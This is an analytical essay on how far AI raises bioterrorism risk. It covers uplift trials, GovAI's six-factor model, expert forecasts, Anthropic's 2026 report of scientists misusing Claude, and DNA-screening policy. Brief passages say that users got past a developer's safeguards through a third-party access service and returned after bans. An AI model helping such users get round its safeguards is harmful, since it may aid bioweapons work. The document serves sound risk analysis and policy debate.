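The institutions' forecasts of what biological design tools would do were better supported than their warnings about novices using chatbots. Bloomfield and colleagues named the remaining obstacles and what might remove them, so readers could check their claims. Laboratory work then confirmed that AI can write a working viral genome, and a direct test confirmed the gap in screening. Laboratory work has not similarly confirmed the warnings about novices.

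The warnings about biological design tools had less evidence of uplift behind them than the warnings about chatbots. Researchers have compared hundreds of people with and without chatbots, but there is no similar body of evidence for design tools. Studies of these tools should measure what they add to the abilities of skilled biologists, who have long altered viruses through trial and error and laboratory evolution. The National Academies noted that methods without AI can already predict some traits of pathogens. A fair trial would give two skilled teams the same harmless design problem, laboratory and amount of time, and let only one team use AI. Until somebody runs such a trial, the lack of null results for design tools does not support the warnings.

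The weakest and most alarming claim is the July 2025 signatories' forecast that AI might make it possible to design a pathogen worse than any in nature. The phage experiment makes that somewhat more plausible, since a few of its viruses outperformed their natural parent. But they did so against laboratory bacteria, after researchers had built and tested hundreds of candidates. Nobody has published evidence that a model can predict what would make a human virus both deadlier and more contagious.

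## Estimate what uplift means for the risk of an attack

A model can do well on every test and still add little to the risk of an attack, because the risk also depends on how many people want to cause mass harm with biology and how often they would succeed at the steps the model doesn't help with. Benchmarks and trials measure neither, so researchers have to estimate both from a short historical record, a few disputed cases and expert judgement.

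### Thirty-six attacks in fifty years

In their 2024 study for RAND, Mouton and colleagues noted that biological attacks are rare. The Global Terrorism Database lists 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.017%. RAND printed the share as 0.0001%, probably because someone didn't convert the fraction to a percentage. The 36 attacks killed about nine people, and at least half of the attacks killed nobody.

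This record counts against any claim that biological terrorism was already common or easy. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, which also limits how high the risk of a deliberate one can have been. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would have been only about 1 in 200. But the record is little help in distinguishing a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.15%, because the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic is 61% in the first case and 93% in the second.

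Public databases of attacks may also omit plots that police foil or plotters abandon, Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI. For one well-known toxin, public sources list about eight American incidents this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States probably intend to use the toxin. Terrorism also comes in waves, so even a complete count of past attacks might be a poor guide to the next decade. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

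A new technology can also make the historical rate of attacks a worse guide, because that rate depends on both how many people wanted to carry out an attack and how many of them could. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, summarises an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give would-be attackers the skills they lack. If he is right, AI might remove a reason that attacks have been rare.

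This record would look much the same if hardly anyone wanted to cause an epidemic. Righetti notes that most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and that a contagious disease could also kill their own supporters. Covid-19 apparently did not make al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. But some people may never have tried because the work looked too hard. How much AI could change the risk depends partly on whether it can supply the skill they lack.

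### Can laboratory skill be put into words?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wanted governments to understand biological models before regulating them, doubts that it can. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes what happened when the Soviet Union sent its anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff received samples and extensive written protocols, but could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They also had to adapt the process to local equipment, conditions and skills. Achieving production took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

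She argues that written instructions leave out personal skills that people may not know they have, as well as knowledge that belongs to a team as a whole. She adds that a beginner can't tell which of a chatbot's answers are wrong.

Brent and McKelvey reply in their 2025 paper for RAND that researchers should stop assuming tacit knowledge is a barrier. They divide practical skill into separate abilities and argue that a language model can explain many of them. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people cannot easily express it, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia post about the paper. Under that definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody writes it down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some know-how can be written down, but denies that this is the only kind that matters.

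Neither side's main case closely resembles a lone attacker with a chatbot. The Soviet staff were trained professionals who still needed in-person help, which is strong evidence that protocols alone can fail. But they were trying to produce a weapon in a factory, and some of their difficulties came from the scale of the work. They also had no tool that could answer questions at any hour.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is the Norwegian extremist who used the internet in 2011 to teach himself to build a bomb. He built it without a language model, so his success is not evidence of AI uplift. They also consider his chemistry more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses, but a procedure with fewer steps can be harder if the material is alive and easily contaminated.

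The experience of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suggests that determination and money are not enough to build a biological weapon. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, in today's money, on weapons of mass destruction. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, possibly in part because it could not keep its cultures sterile, and it turned to a chemical weapon instead. Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that this was in the 1990s, and that much laboratory work has become simpler since.

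Brent and McKelvey also asked three models from 2024 how to reconstruct a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. The draft they released in June, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, says this challenges claims that existing models pose minimal risk. The final version concludes that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". The conversations support only the narrower conclusion that a model can produce correct instructions when an expert asks the questions and checks the answers. Active Site's novices had stronger models and were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than novices without models. However, their success at cell culture without a teacher partly supports Brent and McKelvey's view.

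### GovAI's six-factor model

Righetti's study tries to turn such disagreements into numbers. It covers one threat, an attack by one to five people acting alone that starts an epidemic and kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person. The estimate is a product of six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

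A is the number of people with enough money to try, divided into three groups by education. L is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%. D is the death toll from such an epidemic, about 2.5 million.

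The table gives Righetti's rounded estimates for the other four factors, with and without a much more capable AI system. "Science graduates" are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Group | A | L | L with AI | O | R, per million | R with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
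| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The original's summary tables label O as the share of people who fail at this stage, but its text and arithmetic use O for the share who succeed.

Without the AI system, about 20,000 biologists could make a virus and get past the other obstacles (150,000 × 20% × 67%). If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, and a fifth of the attempts start an epidemic, the risk from biologists is about 0.12% a year. Science graduates add about 0.03% and everyone else about 0.01%. The total of 0.16% is close to the 0.15% from Righetti's simulations. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1.

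The AI system in the table is hypothetical. Righetti assumes that in a controlled trial it enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months, and that it helped graduates write attack plans that judges scored at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. With such a system and no new safeguards, Righetti estimates that the risk would be 1.05% a year, or about one epidemic a century, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages over many years, almost all with no deaths from this cause and a very few with a great many.

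No model appears to have passed either test in a public trial, so it would be wrong to quote 1.05% as the risk from existing chatbots.

Much of the increase also depends on Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates would become twice as willing to attempt an attack if they knew that AI improved their chances. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Without the increase in willingness, and with the table's other figures unchanged, the annual risk would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. If the AI system improved only the graduates' laboratory success, by a factor of eleven, the total risk would roughly triple, to about 0.5%.

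The number of people who succeed also depends on how long they keep trying. Of the people who put in a month of effort, Righetti expects about a third to continue for three months and only 8% to last a year. Without AI, most of the graduates who succeeded would come from the small group who kept going for at least a year. To change the total much, an AI system would also have to help the larger number who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

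The uncertainty is very large. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the AI system and 0.15% to about 13% with it, so the risk without AI could be higher than the central estimate with it. The increase is somewhat less uncertain than either figure, because some of the least certain inputs, such as the chance that a virus spreads, are the same in both. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the study and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These lend some support to Righetti's figures, though the reviewers worked within the same model.

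Righetti also considers an AI system that could identify more dangerous viruses, which is closer to the concern about biological design tools. The annual risk rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

### An example with invented numbers

A smaller calculation, using invented figures, helps show why the number of people who try matters so much. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack in a decade, and each has a 40% chance of success at planning, 50% at acquisition, 2% at production and 25% at release. Each person's chance of completing all four steps is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.1%. On average, there would be 0.1 successful attacks per decade, or one a century.

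| Change | People who try | Expected successes per decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.1 |
| AI doubles success at planning | 100 | 0.2 |
| AI doubles success at planning, and 400 equally able people join in | 500 | 1.0 |
| AI doubles success at planning, and 400 people join in with a tenth of the others' chance of success | 500 | 0.28 |

Doubling the chance of success at any one step doubles the overall chance of success, so better planning raises the relative risk even if production stays very difficult. Sceptics who point to that difficulty may still be right that the absolute risk stays small, since each person's chance has risen only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

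Some steps have more room for improvement than others. Even perfect planning would multiply the total by only 2.5, because people already succeed at planning 40% of the time. Production could improve fiftyfold. A large gain in written plans, like the gains Anthropic has measured, therefore matters much less than an equally large gain in the laboratory would.

The last two rows of the table differ only in how able the newcomers are. Newcomers as capable as the original 100 make attacks five times as frequent, while newcomers with a tenth of that chance of success raise the frequency by less than half. Warnings about novices often include the number of people with access to a chatbot, but most of those people have no wish to cause harm, and many of the rest would have very little chance of success.

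### What experts forecast in 2025

For a 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. With mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on models, it fell back to 0.4%.

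The answers behind these medians varied widely. Righetti, who used the survey's more detailed questions for the GovAI study, reports that answers about laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort and 7% after a year. Estimates of how many science graduates would try ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million each year. Righetti thought some of these answers were unreasonably high and suspected that people had misread the question.

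Respondents were also divided over whether scientists already knew of a virus design that could start an epidemic, with many answers near one extreme or the other. The median of such answers can be a number that hardly anyone believes, so the survey's headline figures are a poor summary of the specialists' views.

Most specialists expected AI models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in the spring of 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied that the median specialist should put the annual risk at 1.5%.

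The 1.5% figure depends on how much a high test score helps a real attacker, and the specialists who predicted the results of Active Site's trial overestimated how much models would help novices. That error is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the current level of risk, although forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to distrust reassuring timelines.

### The misuse Anthropic reported

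Estimates like these would be less speculative if researchers could observe what would-be attackers do with AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

In the first case, a service gave virologists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, Claude took about an hour to draft an application to study how relatives of the smallpox virus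 evade the immune system. The last two cases involved the computer-aided design of venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims.

All of this research could also serve legitimate purposes. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. It considered the cases evidence that researchers connected to "state actors of concern" wanted its models and were willing to break its rules to use them, but not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

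The cases have little bearing on warnings about novices, because the users were trained and several worked on state-supported programmes. They also fall outside GovAI's model, which excludes states. They are more relevant to the concern that AI could speed up the work of people who already have laboratories and expertise. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mainly clerical, partly because Anthropic's safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models. Claude's help was more substantial in the smallpox-related case, where it wrote the central hypothesis and experimental design for a scientist's application. But nobody knows how good the application would have been if the scientist had written it alone or with another company's model, so the marginal risk remains unmeasured.

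Anthropic argued that an innocent explanation is not very reassuring, because capable actors can hide their aims. It cited the Soviet weapons programme, in which thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. That is a fair historical point, but if both a secret weapons programme and an ordinary laboratory would present their work as medical research, that description does little to distinguish them. The military institute and the deliberately vague progress reports in one of the toxin cases are better grounds for suspicion, though neither proves an intention to make a weapon.

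The five cases don't indicate how common misuse is either. Anthropic said it chose the most notable examples for the report. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A company also sees only its own users, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer would not appear in its records.

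Outsiders can't check much of the account, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. Anthropic therefore had reason to want to look responsible. It also used the cases to argue for restricting its strongest biological tools to approved users. But it made the unflattering admission that its safeguards had let some of the work through and that banned users had returned within days.

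Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, read the report before its release and called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more measured, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in which nobody announces a plan to kill everybody, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

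Some coverage lost that nuance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had reported research that could contribute to such weapons, and had not claimed anyone was building one.

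## Decide whether to warn or act before the evidence is in

Righetti's estimates of the annual risk are very uncertain, and no planned trial is likely to make them much more precise soon. Governments, developers and biosecurity institutions have to decide what to do in the meantime. A decision to wait relies on a guess about how much AI helps attackers, just as a decision to act does.

### False alarms and missed dangers

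The first argument for acting early is that an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, so even a small chance of one matters. The second is that trials take longer than the gap between model releases, so a government that waits for results will always have evidence about older models than the ones attackers can use.

Safeguards also take time to build. In May 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The new policy came out 15 months after that deadline and will not take full effect until October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* This is a fairly simple safeguard that both parties support, and it will have taken almost two and a half years.

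Some mistakes are also permanent, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A dangerous model could do harm for years after its release, whereas people would lose six months of use if a harmless one were delayed by that long.

Anyone deciding whether to act can therefore make two kinds of error, a false alarm or a missed danger:

| | AI makes attacks much easier | AI adds little |
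|---|---|---|
| Act now | Pay for the measure and suffer the harm it fails to prevent | Pay for the measure (false alarm) |
| Wait | Suffer the full harm (missed danger) | Pay nothing |

On average, acting is cheaper than waiting if

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability that AI makes attacks much easier, H is the extra harm if it does, r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is what the measure costs.

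Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 10% chance that AI will make biological attacks easier, and that the extra damage would then average $50 billion a year. Screening DNA orders would cost $200 million a year and prevent 40% of that damage. Its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.4 × $50 billion, or $2 billion a year, ten times its cost. A ban on powerful open-weight models would cost $4 billion a year in lost research and products, and would prevent only 20% of the damage because attackers could still use models released earlier. Its expected benefit is $1 billion a year, a quarter of its cost.

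Dividing C by r × H gives the probability above which a measure is worth taking. In this example, it is 1% for screening and 40% for the ban, so someone who thinks the danger is 10% likely should support screening and oppose the ban.

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but the real alternative is often to wait a year for better evidence. Waiting makes sense if the measure is expensive, a good trial is under way and little can go wrong before it ends. It makes less sense to wait before restricting the release of model weights, since a company can postpone a release but can't reverse one.

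### What precaution costs

Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost any restriction. If someone claims the harm would be 100 times greater, the ban in the example is justified at a probability of 0.4% instead of 40%, and few people could confidently say the true probability is lower. The same calculation would justify restricting textbooks, search engines and university microbiology courses.

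Part of the answer is to count large harms on both sides. A restriction that delayed a vaccine could cost many lives in a natural pandemic. Harvard's Belfer Center warns in *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* that weak rules could permit a catastrophe and that excessive ones could slow medical research. The other part is to ask for evidence about p and r, however large H may be, because a frightening scenario doesn't show that the danger is likely or that a proposed rule would prevent it.

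Restrictions do hamper research, and biosecurity institutions have complained about this too. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed the May 2025 order's plan for stronger DNA screening but objected that other parts threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. The White House issued rules on risky pathogen research in July 2026. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought they aimed to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease, Reardon (2026) reported for *Science* in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply the rules in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

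Those rules mainly concern laboratories, but limits on AI would have similar drawbacks. Open-weight models let scientists work with confidential data on their own machines, adapt a model to a narrow problem and study how it works. Banning these models would take those uses away from everyone to stop a very small number of attackers, some of whom would ignore the ban.

Another objection is that governments rarely loosen a rule once they have made it. Officials may be blamed for an attack if they repeal a safeguard, but nobody blames them if keeping it stops researchers from developing a medicine. Established companies may also come to like a rule that burdens their competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this problem, known as regulatory capture, among the risks of screening policy, even though Hopkins works at the Johns Hopkins Center for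 Health Security, which supports screening.

American rules in this field, however, have loosened quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it, and the DNA-screening rules that followed from it lasted about a year before he ordered their replacement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash between administrations" would discourage companies from investing in screening. The fear of permanent rules is more reasonable for laws, which are harder to repeal than presidential orders. Congress can reduce the risk by making a restriction expire unless lawmakers renew it. A scheduled review is a weaker safeguard because the rule survives if the review never happens.

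False alarms also damage an institution's credibility. NTI and the Johns Hopkins center need governments to listen to them about natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as AI. Some politicians were already wary. CSIS reports that Vice President JD Vance urged scepticism when large technology companies called for regulation, because he thought it would crush start-ups and protect those companies.

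Defenders can reply that an institution would lose far more credibility by keeping quiet before an attack. They can also say that a warning isn't false just because no attack followed, since the precautions may have worked or the institution may have described only a small chance. Both points are fair, but an institution could use them to excuse any failed prediction unless it had stated a probability and a date.

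### How much proof each measure needs

Institutions often attached several policy requests to one warning, as if the same evidence supported them all. But the measures differ in how much they would cost, and what good they would do, if AI turned out to add little:

| Measure | Benefit if AI adds little | Evidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and tests of models | Shows that stricter measures are unnecessary | A plausible concern |
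| Screening of DNA orders | Hinders attackers who don't use AI | Screening works at a reasonable cost |
| Safeguards on models that companies run themselves | Little | Tests cannot rule out significant help to attackers |
| Limits on selected biological data or design tools | Little | The particular data or tool provides a dangerous ability |
| Ban on powerful open-weight models | Little or none | Measured uplift beyond the internet and existing models, and reason to think the ban would work |

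Testing AI models requires the least evidence beforehand because its purpose is to produce evidence. It still needs funding, and CSIS complained in 2025 that the Trump administration was proposing cuts to the agencies that do this testing while its AI plan relied on them.

DNA screening checks the customer's reasons for ordering as well as the sequence, and the idea is much older than ChatGPT. Suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first government guidance to 2010. In the earlier example, if attacks without AI cause an average of $1 billion in damage a year and screening prevents 40% of it, screening saves $400 million, twice its cost, even if p is zero.

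Screening can still be a bad policy if it misses dangerous orders or burdens ordinary scientists. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has set targets that would reveal either failure. The 2030 targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants synthetic DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

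Limits on data and design tools require more specific evidence. Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 RAND report proposing nine protective measures, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She suggested giving only legitimate scientists access to the data most open to misuse, while producing more of the data needed to cure diseases. But Owens (2026) pointed out in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that such restrictions could slow science. A narrow restriction is easier to justify, but only if someone has shown which data matter.

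A ban on open-weight models depends most on the uplift claim because it would have little other safety benefit. People have already downloaded earlier open models, so banning the next one can prevent only the harm it would add to theirs. The 2025 laboratory trial did not detect a benefit from even the best closed models without their safety filters, so it gives little support to a ban on weaker open ones, though newer models might be different. Nobody can recall weights after release, which is a good reason to test a powerful model first and hold it back while the tests are running. It isn't enough to justify a permanent ban on models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

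### What the warnings helped to bring about

The biological provisions of Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, mostly called for research and screening. According to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the order commissioned a Department of Homeland Security report to the president and a National Academies study of biological design tools, both to understand how AI could worsen or reduce biological risks. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, but did not ban open-weight models.

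The screening provision led the White House science office (OSTP) to publish its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Under it, agencies were to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework. Despite the revocation, the National Academies published its study in March 2025, and its findings were less alarming than many of the earlier warnings.

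The institutions' influence on the 2023 order is only partly documented. RAND had access to lawmakers. In 2023 testimony that RAND published, its president, Jason Matheny, told the House Intelligence Committee that synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security. Matheny's colleague Alstott gave the Senate his recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), six weeks before Biden signed the order. RAND also acknowledged giving the White House initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions.

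Politico reported that RAND had a larger role and that its staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing the biological provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in a 2024 letter to Matheny, alleging an "outsized role" and claiming that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. The letter is weak evidence for this, since much of it accuses RAND and the Biden administration of censorship. Matching recommendations don't show who wrote a provision either, because several groups were proposing similar things. Cruz also raised ties to funders, which might explain how RAND gained access but don't show that the donors dictated the order.

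NTI released its report on the day Biden signed the order, so the published report cannot have influenced it, although its authors may have spoken to officials earlier. RAND's interim study of chatbots came out only two weeks before the signing, probably too late to change much. RAND's null result came three months after the order.

It is also uncertain whether the institutions' warnings led developers to strengthen their safeguards, because Anthropic's chief executive had been giving much the same warning since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards after testing their own models, partly with benchmarks that biosecurity researchers had built, so the institutions did influence how companies measure the danger. OpenAI now also runs a competition that pays outsiders up to $50,000 for finding a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional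 Research Service.

In June 2026, many of the people in this dispute agreed on a policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, helped to organise an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, NTI, SecureBio and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security signed it. Sayash Kapoor, whose 2024 paper had asked for evidence of marginal risk, also signed, as did Drew Endy, who had said that having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake the soufflé. Other signatories included the head of policy at EleutherAI, which develops open models, and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA.

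The letter could attract such a wide group because signing it did not require agreement about uplift. It calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories agree about screening, but not that AI already helps attackers. The AI companies also had little to lose, since compulsory screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers. The suppliers' support is more impressive, although those that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to screen too.

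The White House published its new screening policy on 5 November 2026. The letter can't have started that process, because Trump had ordered a new policy more than a year earlier. Under the policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI, NIST will test the screening systems, and researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. NTI still wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that also covers privately funded buyers.

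王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what several experts told *Science* about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Endy considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gronvall wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

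### How to write a warning that people can check

An institution can warn of a danger before the evidence is in without claiming to have it. In its warning, it should first state when the danger is likely to arrive. Amodei's 2023 forecast did this, but many other warnings were no more specific than "soon."

A good warning also separates existing models from future ones. In *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters*, a July 2023 comment to the White House science office, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that "Today, AI could fill that knowledge gap" for people without the expertise to make a weapon. Because "today" suggests an existing danger and "could" only a possible one, a policymaker could not tell whether the chatbots of 2023 had this ability or whether anyone had tested them.

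The warning should name its evidence and claim no more than that evidence supports. NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, explained her signature on the 2026 letter by noting that AI outperforms many virologists on questions about laboratory skills, a benchmark result that readers can look up. She then wrote, less cautiously than the letter, that AI and DNA synthesis together "can meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse", but a benchmark can't establish that.

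The hardest requirement is for an institution to say in advance what would change its mind. "A trial that finds no effect" is too vague, because a small trial may miss a large effect. Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. Someone who had thought such an effect 20% likely should have lowered that estimate to about 14% after the null result. If the trial had had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the estimate should have fallen to about 3%. An institution should therefore say how large a trial must be and which models it must cover.

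For example, an institution might forecast a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, a public model will double novices' odds of completing Active Site's core tasks. It would add that no trial has shown this effect for existing models, and that it will withdraw the forecast if a trial with 90% power finds no such effect from the best models of 2028. If the institution made ten separate forecasts at 20%, about two should come true, so the other eight would not be false alarms. Critics could check whether its forecasts came true about as often as it expected.

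Reassurances should meet the same standards as warnings. RAND's sweeping reassurance to newsletter readers in January 2024 did not, because RAND had tested only two models. The NSCEB staff's more careful statement that month met most of the standards, but the staff did not say what result would have changed their conclusion.
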